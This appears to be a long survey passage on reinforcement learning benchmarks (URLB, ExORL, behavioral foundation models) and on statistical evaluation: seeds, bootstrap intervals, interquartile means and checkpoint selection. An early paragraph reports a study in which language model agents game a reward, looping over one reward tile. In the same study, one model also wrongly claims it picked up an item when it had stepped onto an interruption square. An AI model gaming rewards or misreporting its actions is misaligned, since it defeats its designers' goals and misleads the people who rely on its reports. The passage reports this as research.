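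Leike and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, which learned to earn the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden scores. This was unsurprising, since neither had a way to handle goals it couldn't observe. They defend the fairness of scoring agents on such goals by arguing that designers of real systems will also leave things out, and that general methods, such as avoiding irreversible changes, might help. However, each hidden function fits only its own grid, so a good score doesn't show that a method would recognize other kinds of damage.

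Ray and colleagues address the criticism that, in their approach, a designer can get the cost function wrong as easily as the reward. They suggest learning costs from human feedback, and expect a rule such as "do not strike a human" to carry over between tasks better than a reward does. Safety Gym's standard costs are all written by hand, so its scores can't test these ideas.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of the grids without explaining the goal. In a boat race that rewards stepping on arrow tiles, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. Some failures came from the missing instructions. When they told a version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. A version that reasons at length before acting scored 48 without that instruction. Training smaller models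 on the visible reward increased that reward but did not improve the hidden score.

The reasoning version of Qwen3 also got a nearly perfect hidden score on the interruption problem. In its written reasoning, it misidentified the interruption square as an item to collect. It walked onto the square, froze, and wrote that it had picked the item up.

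## URLB: learning before the task is known

In most of the benchmarks so far, the agent learns from the start with a reward that a designer wrote for the task. In URLB, the agent first practices controlling a simulated body without a task, then gets a task and a short time to learn it. The benchmark tests whether this practice helps the agent learn the task faster than an agent that starts from scratch.

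The idea comes from language and image models, which train on large amounts of unlabeled data before anyone adapts them to a particular use.

### Two million steps of practice

URLB takes its simulated world from the DeepMind Control Suite and uses three bodies with four tasks each:

- **Walker**, a two-legged body that moves in a vertical plane: stand, walk, run, flip
- **Quadruped**, a four-legged body: stand, walk, run, jump
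- **Jaco**, a robot arm with a three-fingered gripper: reach a target at the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right

Laskin and colleagues fixed the procedure for every algorithm:

1. The agent practices for up to 2 million steps without seeing a task reward. It learns from a reward that it computes for itself.
2. The software saves a copy of the agent after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps.
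3. Each copy trains on one task for 100,000 steps with the task's reward. This phase is called *fine-tuning*.
4. The score is the copy's return divided by that of a standard agent that trained on the task, with its reward, for 2 million steps.

For example, an agent that practiced with a method called Disagreement and saw only camera images had a return of 154 on Walker's running task. The reference agent's return was 796, so the score is 154 / 796, or 19 percent. Unlike most normalized scores, this one doesn't subtract the return of a random policy.

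A score near 100 percent on every task would count as solving the benchmark. It would mean that an agent could learn in 100,000 steps with a reward what normally takes 2 million. These budgets are in frames, and an agent that sees images holds each action for two frames, so its 100,000 frames of fine-tuning amount to 50,000 decisions.

### Rewards that need no task

Laskin and colleagues compared eight algorithms that differ only in how they compute the practice reward. In the formulas below, z is a list of numbers that describes the current observation. It contains either the body's positions and velocities or a network's summary of an image.

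**Prediction error.** ICM trains a network to predict the next observation from the current one and the action. The reward is the size of its mistake:

reward = ‖predicted next z − actual next z‖²

The agent therefore seeks out situations that the network can't predict yet, which are probably new to it. RND works similarly, but its network predicts the output of a second network with fixed random weights. Both can fail when something is random. For example, a television showing static would stay unpredictable, so the agent could keep earning reward by watching it. Disagreement avoids this by training five prediction networks and rewarding the variance among their predictions. With enough experience, all five predict the same average for the static, and the reward disappears.

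**Coverage of states.** APT rewards observations that are far from others the agent has collected:

reward = Σ log ‖z − zⱼ‖

The sum runs over the nearest neighbors zⱼ of z in a random sample of past observations. ProtoRL instead measures the distance to representative points, which it finds by clustering the agent's experience.

**Distinguishable skills.** DIAYN gives the policy a randomly chosen skill number w from 1 to 16, and trains a classifier to guess that number from what the body does:

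reward = log q(w | z) + log 16

Here q is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct skill. The reward is 0 when q is at chance level (1/16) and about 2.8 when q is 1. A high reward therefore requires each skill to look different from the others. APS combines skills with coverage by adding APT's reward to a term that links what the agent observes to its skill.

### What practice achieved

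No algorithm solved the benchmark in 2021, and the best scored between 40 and 70 percent. When agents had exact positions and velocities, training from scratch was competitive with most pretraining methods.

Laskin and colleagues name APT and ProtoRL as the best algorithms with exact measurements and ICM as the best with images, but their detailed results fit this poorly. With measurements and the full 2 million steps of practice, Disagreement had a higher return than APT on every Quadruped and arm task. With images, Disagreement did best on all four Walker tasks and RND on all four Quadruped tasks.

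Longer practice often didn't help. The researchers plotted 18 curves, one for each combination of reward family, body and type of observation, and in nine of them performance stayed flat or fell as practice continued. These two cases, both with exact measurements, show how different the effect can be. Each number is an average return over the body's four tasks:

| Steps of practice | Disagreement, Quadruped | APS, arm |
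|---|---|---|
| None | 254 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 286 | 165 |
| 2 million | 673 | 84 |

APS had the highest return on eight of the twelve tasks after 100,000 steps of pretraining, but after 2 million steps it did worse on the robot arm tasks than an agent with no pretraining.

Skill methods did worst overall. Laskin and colleagues suspect that these methods learn too few skills and that the skills are often useless. Most Gym tasks end when the agent falls, so every skill has to involve staying upright. In the Control Suite, where a fall doesn't end the episode, the easiest way to produce 16 distinguishable skills may be to lie on the ground in 16 different positions.

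Most algorithms lost 20 to 50 percent of their performance when the agent received images instead of exact measurements. With images, Disagreement's average return on Quadruped after 2 million steps of practice was 197, less than the 224 of an agent that hadn't practiced. The same method had more than doubled the return on Quadruped when the agent received exact measurements.

### The same practice with a better learner

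Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, raised the best score with images from 39.0 to 93.6 percent, mostly by changing what the agent keeps from its practice rather than how it practices.

Laskin and colleagues' agents keep a policy and a critic, which both depend on the practice reward. Rajeswar and colleagues' agent also learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what its actions will do. The model remains useful when the task changes because the body still moves the same way.

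| Agent | Practice reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | None | 17.7% |
| Standard agent | Disagreement | 39.0% |
| World model | None | 28.2% |
| World model (Plan2Explore) | Disagreement | 76.6% |
| The same, with selective fine-tuning | Disagreement | 83.1% |
| The same, with planning | Disagreement | 88.9% |
| Final method | Surprise (LBS) | 93.6% |

Practice raises the world-model agent's score from 28.2 to 76.6 percent. But the choice of practice reward matters less than the agent that uses it. Replacing Disagreement with LBS, which rewards observations that surprise the model, comes with a gain of less than 5 points. Adding a world model to Disagreement gains almost 38 points, and better fine-tuning adds another 12.

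*Selective fine-tuning* means discarding the parts of the agent that practice has made unhelpful. The agent always keeps its world model and discards its critic, which learned to predict the practice reward. It keeps its policy for Walker and Quadruped but discards it for the arm. The arm earns reward only near its target, and a policy trained to explore tends to move the hand away from it. This may also be why APS got worse on the arm with more practice, since URLB's standard procedure keeps the policy for every body.

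The 93.6 percent average also includes some weaker results. On Walker, the final method's return was 117 percent of the reference agent's for flipping, but only 75 percent for running.

### ExORL: keeping the data

Practice also produces recordings, which can be more useful than the policy that made them. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, built a benchmark called ExORL on this idea. It has three steps:

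1. **Collect:** one of URLB's eight algorithms, or a random policy, explores for a million steps.
2. **Relabel:** the software calculates the reward that a given task would have paid at each recorded step.
3. **Learn:** an offline algorithm trains a policy on the relabeled data.

The same dataset can serve many tasks. On Walker, one dataset was enough to nearly solve standing and walking, although running remained well below the best possible performance. Yarats and colleagues also compared ProtoRL's exploratory data with data from an agent learning to stand. Policies trained on the exploratory data scored 106 percent higher on average over four Walker tasks.

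Plain TD3 usually beat algorithms designed for offline learning, even though SAC, which also lacks their safeguards, had failed badly on D4RL. Exploratory data contain a wider range of actions, so they are more likely to include examples that correct a wrong value estimate. The safeguards can even hurt performance, because TD3+BC stays close to recorded actions that weren't aimed at the task.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the offline algorithms, because Yarats and colleagues had tuned them on data from an agent learning a single task. In *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues also found that varied data can hurt offline methods, which did considerably worse when recordings from related tasks were added. Increasing scale in the right places mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

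More exploration isn't always better either. On the arm, data from random actions beat data from all eight exploration algorithms, which had pushed the arm into positions outside its workspace. On Walker, random data became more useful as the dataset grew. Yarats and colleagues concluded from this that walking isn't a hard exploration problem.

### Acting on a new reward without training

*Zero-shot* evaluation removes fine-tuning as well. The agent trains on recordings without rewards, then receives a reward function and has to act on it immediately. Agents built for this are often called *behavioral foundation models*.

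Most of them describe each state s with a list of learned features, φ(s), and assume that any task's reward is approximately a weighted sum of those features:

r(s) ≈ φ(s) · z

The weights z identify the task. The agent trains with many random values of z. It learns a policy that takes z as an input and learns to predict ψ, the discounted sum of future features after each action. The value of an action is then ψ · z.

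Suppose the two features are forward speed and height, and the new task's reward is twice the speed plus the height, so z = (2, 1). The agent predicts ψ = (10, 40) for one action and (30, 20) for another. Their values are 2 × 10 + 40 = 60 and 2 × 30 + 20 = 80, so it picks the second. In practice, the features are abstract numbers that a network finds, and ψ also depends on z because the agent's later actions depend on the task.

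At test time, the software calculates the reward for a sample of recorded states and finds the z that best reproduces those rewards, usually by minimizing the total squared error (least squares).

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, compared ways of learning the features. They trained on exploratory data from ExORL, using four seeds. FB and PSM learn features that help predict which states a policy will visit. The researchers' own method, RLDP, learns to predict the features of the next few states and keeps the features from becoming too similar. The table gives average returns over each body's four tasks, where the maximum is about 1,000:

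| Body | Random features | FB | PSM | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 198 | 764 | 712 | 624 |
| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 434 | 436 |
| Quadruped | 171 | 554 | 546 | 613 |
| Point mass | 183 | 610 | 629 | 671 |
| All | 170 | 576 | 580 | 586 |

Learning the features matters a lot, but the overall averages for the three methods are too close to rank them. FB's lead on Walker also depends on a suspiciously high score of 977 for flipping, which is higher than its score for standing.

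How the software finds z can matter as much as the features. Suppose one of 1,000 sampled states is the goal, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. Weights that predict 0 everywhere have a total squared error of only 1, but they don't indicate where the goal is.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, address this with a method called BLS. It starts from the least-squares answer and adjusts z to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states, without moving too far from the original predictions. They tested it on nine OGBench tasks with exact measurements, five in mazes and four that involve handling objects. The features and the trained policy stayed the same:

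| Features | Success with least squares | Success with BLS |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% |
| FB | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% |

FB leads TD-JEPA by 8 points with least squares, but the two are nearly tied with BLS. A researcher who used only least squares would have concluded that FB's pretraining was clearly better. In one maze, raising the number of HILP features from 50 to 500 cut the success rate from 74 to 9 percent with least squares, but only from 88 to 80 percent with BLS.

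Tu and colleagues also tested ReLA and LoLA, two methods from 2025 that adjust z by practicing the new task for 20 episodes. Averaged over the five kinds of features, ReLA succeeded 20.8 percent of the time and LoLA 27.7 percent, compared with 28.7 percent for least squares and 35.1 percent for BLS, which don't practice. The scores are low, especially for handling objects. On a task with two cubes, no agent passed 4 percent with least squares, and the best reached 26 percent with BLS.

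The name "zero-shot" is also misleading. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the term usually means succeeding at a new task on the first attempt with no prior data about it, whereas these agents need a set of states labeled with the new reward. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, add that nobody can produce those labels in advance if the reward comes from a user's reactions. The agent then has to act to find out what earns reward, and Bagot and colleagues propose using the pretrained model to guide this exploration.

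### Three bodies and an unchanged world

URLB has twelve tasks but only three bodies, and the tasks for each body overlap. Walker has to stand before it can walk, and the arm's four tasks differ only in where the target is. So if a method happens to suit one body, that affects a third of the score. None of the tasks requires the agent to combine several skills in order, as cooking or assembling something would. Laskin and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are far simpler than real robotics.

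Many of the tasks also require behavior close to what exploration produces anyway. An agent that seeks new positions will move its legs a lot, which is useful preparation for walking. URLB can't show whether the same practice would help with a task that an exploring agent rarely encounters, such as opening a particular latch.

The body and its surroundings are almost identical during practice and fine-tuning. Rajeswar and colleagues say this makes the benchmark easier for agents with world models, and they call for benchmarks that change both the appearance and the physics between the two phases. They tried a limited version by adding delays, sensor noise and changes to the robot after practice. Agents that had practiced still did better than agents trained from scratch for 100,000 frames. With mild or moderate changes, the Quadruped that had practiced walked better than one trained from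 scratch on the altered body for ten times as long.

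## How many runs a comparison needs and how scores are combined

An algorithm's score changes when someone trains it again, even with the same code and settings. Researchers usually train each algorithm only three to ten times per task, so chance can decide which of two similar algorithms scores higher. The method of combining scores from different tasks can also change the algorithms' ranking.

### Why the same algorithm scores differently

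Training starts from random network weights, the agent tries random actions, and the environment may add its own randomness. Small differences between runs can grow because an agent's policy determines what experience it collects next. For example, a Hopper agent that happens to hop early gets more practice at hopping, while another may learn only to stand still.

Setting the seed does not fully control the variation between runs, because graphics processors can still round results slightly differently each time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for setting every seed in a training program, but warns that even the strictest option may not cover every operation. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained an Atari agent with 100 different seeds, then repeated the training with the same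 seeds. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated.

*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies how to remove sources of randomness one at a time. An exactly repeatable run helps you find errors in code, but it doesn't show how the algorithm would do with other seeds. A fixed set of seeds may also suit one algorithm better than another.

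The best-known demonstration is by Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), who trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves were far apart, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, yet chance was the only difference between the groups. If the two groups had been runs of different algorithms, one algorithm would have looked clearly better.

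Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, about six of those splits would show a significant difference by chance. The experiment therefore shows what can happen with five runs, but not how often it happens. Still, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

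### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected an average. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true average, meaning the average over unlimited runs.

The *bootstrap* estimates such an interval from the runs themselves. With five runs on one task, it works like this:

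1. Draw five scores at random from the five, putting each one back before the next draw. Some scores will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Average the five drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages.

Henderson and colleagues used a variant of this method and found that DDPG averaged 5,037 points on HalfCheetah, with an interval from 3,664 to 6,574. TRPO's interval was 999 to 1,464, so DDPG was clearly better. ACKTR, a method related to TRPO, averaged 3,888, with an interval from 2,288 to 5,131, which overlaps DDPG's.

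The difference between two algorithms' scores may be real even when their confidence intervals overlap, so it needs its own interval. On Walker2d, ACKTR's average was 44 percent higher than DDPG's, but the interval for that difference ran from −81 to 112 percent, so the experiment could not show which algorithm was better.

For a benchmark with many tasks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a bootstrap *stratified by task*. It draws runs separately for each task, so every task keeps its original number of runs, then combines all the drawn scores into one summary. Without stratification, a draw might contain Pong nine times and leave out Seaquest.

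Combining tasks also makes the interval more dependable. Five runs on each of 26 games give 130 scores, and good luck in one game partly cancels bad luck in another. Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against 200 runs per game. Intervals for all the games combined were reliable with about five to ten runs per game, while those for a single game needed at least 20 to 30.

With three runs, even the combined intervals were too narrow. One reason is that drawing from N observed scores multiplies their estimated spread by √((N − 1)/N). This makes the interval for an average about 18 percent too narrow with three runs and about 5 percent too narrow with ten.

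The stratified bootstrap also treats the list of tasks as fixed, so it estimates what would happen if someone repeated the experiment on the same games. When Agarwal and colleagues drew the games at random as well, to estimate how an algorithm would do on a different set, the intervals became much wider.

### What three, five and twenty seeds can show

Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly more seeds reduce the uncertainty. They trained all eight methods in CRAX 20 times on the easiest level of every task, and calculated the half-width of the 95 percent interval as a percentage of the average:

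| Seeds | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With five seeds, a method that averages 100 points would typically have a confidence interval from 78 to 122, so it would be hard to distinguish from a competitor that is really 10 percent better. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many runs.

Results from three seeds can also look more precise than they are. On two tasks, reaching with an arm and pushing a block, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 varied more.

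The number of seeds needed depends on the task. With ten seeds, the half-width of the confidence interval was about 5 percent on Goal and Circle but about 30 percent on three harder tasks, where the agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful.

The number of runs needed also depends on the size of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by comparing SPR, an algorithm for the Atari 100k benchmark, with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised artificially. Using the median over games, they needed 25 runs per game to detect a 25 percent improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10 percent improvement. They needed fewer runs with the interquartile mean.

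Sigaud's *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning* suggests at least 15 seeds as a rule of thumb. It also mentions AdaStop, a method that adds seeds one at a time until the difference is clear. An ordinary statistical test isn't suitable for this, because repeating it after every new run gives many chances to find a difference by luck.

Researchers disagree about whether to use significance tests. Sigaud recommends Welch's t-test, which allows the two algorithms' scores to vary by different amounts. Agarwal and colleagues prefer to report the size of the improvement with its confidence interval. A significance test can miss a real improvement when there are few runs, and it can count a trivial improvement as significant when there are enough of them.

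### Four summaries of the same scores

Suppose that an agent has these normalized scores on eight tasks:

0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 3, 40

There are four common ways to summarize them:

- The **mean** is the sum divided by eight, or 5.83.
- The **median** is halfway between the two middle scores, or 0.90.
- The **interquartile mean** drops the two lowest and two highest scores and averages the rest, which gives 0.875.
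- The **optimality gap** is the average amount by which the scores fall short of 1, counting scores above 1 as no shortfall. Here it is (1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 8 = 0.325. Lower is better.

The mean suggests an agent almost six times as good as the reference player, although five of its eight scores are no higher than 1. The other three summaries hide different things, as you can see by changing some of the scores:

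| Summary | Original scores | 40 falls to 20 | Three lowest fall to 0 | Two lowest rise to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.83 | 3.33 | 5.75 | 5.94 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Optimality gap | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.40 | 0.213 |

The mean mostly reflects the single score of 40. This happens in practice too. Agarwal and colleagues found that two Atari agents had normalized scores above 50 in the game James Bond, and a score of 50 in one game adds about 0.9 to an average over 55 games.

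The median doesn't change in any of these cases. An agent can fail completely on almost half the tasks without lowering it. The median is also biased when there are few runs, because chance changes which games end up in the middle. On Atari 100k, the expected median for the algorithm SPR differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, while its average lead over DrQ, another algorithm, was 0.08.

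The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores, so it is less sensitive to chance than the median, and extreme scores can't dominate it. Agarwal and colleagues calculate it from the individual runs of all tasks together, not from task averages. With 26 games and five runs each, it averages roughly the middle 65 of 130 scores.

The optimality gap counts any score above 1 as 1. That makes sense if the goal is to match the reference player, but it means that scores of 1.2 and 40 count the same.

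### Whether the interquartile mean ignores the hardest tasks

In the last column of the table, the agent improves greatly on its two worst tasks, but its interquartile mean stays the same. Critics can reasonably object that these may be the tasks researchers most want to solve. In Atari, the lowest scores often come from games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where points are hard to find. An algorithm's first progress on such a game may not raise its interquartile mean, even though slight improvements on ordinary games do.

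Agarwal and colleagues reply that no single number is enough, and recommend reporting the optimality gap as well. For anyone interested mainly in the hardest tasks, they suggest the average of the lowest quarter of runs. The order of Atari algorithms changed when they compared them this way. Recent algorithms had higher interquartile means, but seemed to do worse on the games where they scored below the human tester.

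This answers the objection only if researchers report the additional numbers. An agent could fail completely on several of the 57 Atari games and still have an interquartile mean of 13.86, the score DiscoRL achieved.

### Performance profiles and the probability of improvement

A *performance profile* shows the whole range of scores. For every threshold τ, it plots the share of runs that score above τ:

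profile(τ) = number of scores above τ / total number of scores

For the eight scores in the example, the profile is 5/8 at a threshold of 0.5, 3/8 at 1 and 2/8 at 2. It stays at 1/8 from 3 to just below 40. One exceptional run can therefore raise the curve by at most 1/8 at any threshold.

If one algorithm's curve is higher everywhere, it has a larger share of runs above any given target. More often, the curves cross. On the full Atari benchmark, IQN did better than Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, at thresholds of 2 and above, but worse below 2. Which one looks better depends on whether you care more about very high scores or about reaching a moderate level in more games.

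The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a run of algorithm X beats a run of algorithm Y on a randomly chosen task. To estimate it, researchers compare every run of X with every run of Y on each task, count a tie as half a win, and average the results over tasks.

Suppose algorithm X scores 3, 5 and 10 in three runs of a task and algorithm Y scores 4, 6 and 7. X wins four of the nine pairwise comparisons, or 44 percent, although its average is higher (6 versus about 5.7). This percentage doesn't depend on the size of the wins, so an algorithm that is 1 percent better on every task can get the same value as one that is twice as good.

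### What changed when researchers recalculated the Atari scores

Published medians on Atari 100k mostly came from three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained six versions of the main algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games, then trained one of the six another 100 times per game. These 18,200 runs took between 2,400 and 3,600 days of processor time. The researchers then drew small groups of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

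The medians varied so much that some published comparisons could easily have gone the other way. DER and OTR are two versions of Rainbow adapted to learn from little data. OTR had higher published scores, but the new runs suggested that DER may be better. Other improvements held up, including DrQ's lead over DER. With five runs per game and the standard test settings for both, the interval for that lead was 0.01 to 0.21, entirely above zero.

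Results on other benchmarks were similarly uncertain. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat. On the 16 Procgen games, the probability of improvement was only 50 to 70 percent for several of the claimed improvements, and 40 to 50 percent for UCB-DrAC over an algorithm it had been reported to beat.

This doesn't mean that the newer algorithms are no better. Many of the experiments were simply too small to show it.

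### Scoring the last policy or the best one

Policies often get worse as well as better during training, so researchers can score either the final policy or a *checkpoint*, a copy saved earlier in the run. If they test many checkpoints and report the highest score, that score will usually be too high.

Suppose a policy's true score stays at 100 throughout training, and each test has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten test scores will then be about 115 on average. The extra 15 points come entirely from selecting the highest score.

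Inconsistent scoring skewed a well-known comparison on Atari 100k. The paper introducing the CURL algorithm reported the highest of ten evaluations during training and compared it with DER's ordinary scores. Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule and found strong evidence that DER was better, with scores far above CURL's published results.

Reporting only the best of several settings inflates scores. SUNRISE used the best of eight settings for each game, with three runs per setting. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this by giving DER a setting that did nothing, then picking the best of eight groups of identical experiments. This reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent gain over DER.

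Henderson and colleagues noted that some researchers have reported only their best runs. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that choosing seeds creates a multiple-comparisons problem, because the more runs you look through, the more likely you are to find a good one by chance.

Reporting only the best run is not a fair test, even if a company would train several agents and use the best. Agarwal and colleagues argue that "train N agents and keep the best" is a different algorithm, and that the best of N runs is only one result from it. A fair test would repeat the whole procedure several times and count the training of all N agents.

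Choosing a checkpoint can be legitimate if the choice and the final score use different episodes. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared three rules for choosing a policy, using PPO on seven continuous-control tasks with 30 seeds each:

- keep the last policy
- keep the policy with the best average over the 50 most recent training episodes
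- test policies regularly on five separate episodes and keep the best, at an extra cost of about 20 percent of the training

To judge the choices, they estimated every policy's return from 500 other starting positions. Choosing by separate testing gave a better policy than either of the other rules in about 66 percent of comparisons, and tied in 8 percent. Its advantage was greatest when performance had dropped late in training, as expected, because the last policy is then a poor choice. Relying on training episodes was often little better than keeping the last policy. An average over 50 training episodes mixes the results of several policies, and the agent has also learned from those episodes.

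However, the last policy was usually not bad. Echevarrieta and colleagues divided training into three stages, which gave 21 combinations of task and stage. In 20 of them, the last policy typically achieved at least three-quarters of the improvement from the worst policy to the best.

Scoring the last policy shows whether an algorithm keeps what it has learned, while scoring a properly chosen checkpoint shows the performance a user could get by running extra tests. Researchers can justify either, but a comparison is fair only if every algorithm follows the same rule.

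### Ranking algorithms instead of averaging their scores

Researchers can also rank the algorithms on each task and combine the ranks instead of averaging scores. This requires no human or expert reference scores, and a huge score in one game counts no more than any other first place.

Ranks discard the size of each difference, so a one-point lead counts as much as a thousand-point lead, even if the one-point lead is due to chance.

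An average rank can also depend on which other algorithms are in the comparison. Suppose that A beats B on three tasks and B beats A on two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Now add algorithm C, which comes last on the first three tasks and between B and A on the other two:

| | Tasks 1 to 3 | Tasks 4 and 5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
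| C | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

B now leads A, although neither algorithm's scores have changed.

Elo, the rating system used in chess, works with pairwise wins instead. It gives every algorithm a rating θ and predicts that algorithm i beats algorithm j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((θⱼ − θᵢ)/400))

A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91 percent. But a single rating can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

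Other methods treat each task as a voter that ranks the algorithms. One of them, Soft Condorcet Optimization, looks for ratings whose order disagrees as little as possible with these rankings.

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) studies how to rank agents reliably with fewer scores. A program repeatedly picks a task and two agents, receives a score for each agent, and updates its ranking. It can then choose informative tasks more often instead of testing everything equally.

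They tested this on artificial data and on published scores for eight Atari players, including a human and a random policy, over 57 games. The table shows the percentage of agent pairs ranked in the wrong order, averaged over 10,000 steps. In the artificial data shown here, the ranking of agents is mostly the same from task to task.

| Method | Artificial data | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging scores | 0.2% | 26.0% |
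| Elo | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Choosing a representative set of tasks | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Averaging was the best method on the artificial data and by far the worst on Atari. But nobody knows the true order of the Atari players, so Lanctot and colleagues defined it as the ranking that disagrees least with the rankings on the 57 games. Soft Condorcet Optimization has an advantage here because it optimizes almost the same measure. Averaging takes the size of each win into account, so it can produce a different order without that order being wrong.

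The agents' ranking also varies from game to game. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and on 15 of the 57 games, at least eight of those pairs are in a different order from the overall ranking. A method that concentrates on the wrong games can therefore give misleading results. Nash averaging, which gives more weight to tasks where the agents do badly, had this problem and performed poorly.

There is little evidence so far that active task selection helps on Atari. Most of the methods, including Elo and Soft Condorcet Optimization, picked tasks at random. Choosing a representative set of tasks did best on artificial data when rankings differed greatly between tasks, but on Atari it did slightly worse than Elo with random tasks.

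The approach also suits finished agents better than learning algorithms. The Atari experiment used 20,000 simulated scores, which is practical if each one requires only playing a game. Comparing algorithms requires scores from separate training runs, and 20,000 runs would be more than Agarwal and colleagues used in their entire Atari 100k study.

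## How tuning, budget and choice of tasks change the ranking

Training with more seeds makes an algorithm's score more precise, but the score can still change with the hyperparameters, the code, the amount of data the agent gets and the choice of tasks. Any of these can change the ranking of algorithms.

### How a retuned Rainbow caught up with SimPLe

The 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark come from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (preprint 2019, conference paper 2020). The paper introduced SimPLe, an algorithm that learns to predict a game's next frames and rewards, then trains a PPO agent inside this learned model. The paper also reported that SimPLe outperformed Rainbow and PPO even when those two had twice as many interactions with the game.

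Rainbow's standard settings are designed for 200 million frames. The agent makes 20,000 decisions before it starts learning, then updates its network once every four decisions. If training is limited to 100,000 decisions, the agent uses a fifth of them before it starts learning and makes about 20,000 updates in total.

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) changed three of these settings in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* Their agent, the version of Rainbow called DER in the previous section, started learning after 1,600 decisions, updated its network after every decision, and added up rewards over 20 steps instead of 3 before relying on its value estimate. It therefore made about 98,000 updates. DER matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 decisions and was about 25 percent ahead after 100,000. It scored higher than SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games.

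In *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, Kielak (2020) gave Rainbow eight updates per decision, 32 times the usual rate. This agent, OTR, beat SimPLe on 13 of the 26 games and lost on the rest. It trained in under 24 hours on eight processor cores, whereas SimPLe took more than three weeks.

Kielak argues that SimPLe did well because it trained so much on each piece of data, not because of its learned model. Scores on the game Freeway support this. SimPLe's developers had reported one of their largest gains there, but OTR scored 25 points to SimPLe's 16.7. Kielak found a similar effect with another algorithm, EBU. In published results, EBU beat DQN on 20 of 25 games, but it won only 14 when DQN updated its network after every decision.

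SimPLe's developers had also tuned Rainbow for small amounts of data, but according to Kielak they did not disclose the settings. The later studies compared their retuned agents with SimPLe's published scores and did not retune SimPLe. Their results undermine the claim that SimPLe was better, but they don't show how well SimPLe could do if it were tuned as carefully.

### What 162,864 policies show about tuning

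Tuning has become harder as algorithms have grown more complicated. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) counts 3 hyperparameters in the original Q-learning algorithm of 1989, 16 in DQN, 25 in Rainbow and 34 in Agent57.

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning matters in offline learning. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using almost a million hours of GPU time. Half of the datasets are Atari recordings, and the rest come from Minari's maze, robot and locomotion tasks. They tried about 200 hyperparameter settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset.

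The first comparison covered several algorithms, using their developers' code and recommended settings, or the closest published settings. BCQ, which considers only actions similar to the recorded ones, scored higher than IQL. After tuning, IQL ranked above BCQ on the same 49 datasets, by both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap. But the tuned versions also used different code, so tuning may not explain the whole change.

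No algorithm was best on all the tasks. ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions instead of one at a time, led on the continuous-control tasks. On Atari, where only five of the algorithms ran, filtered behavior cloning came first and ordinary behavior cloning second. CQL came last on continuous control but third on Atari.

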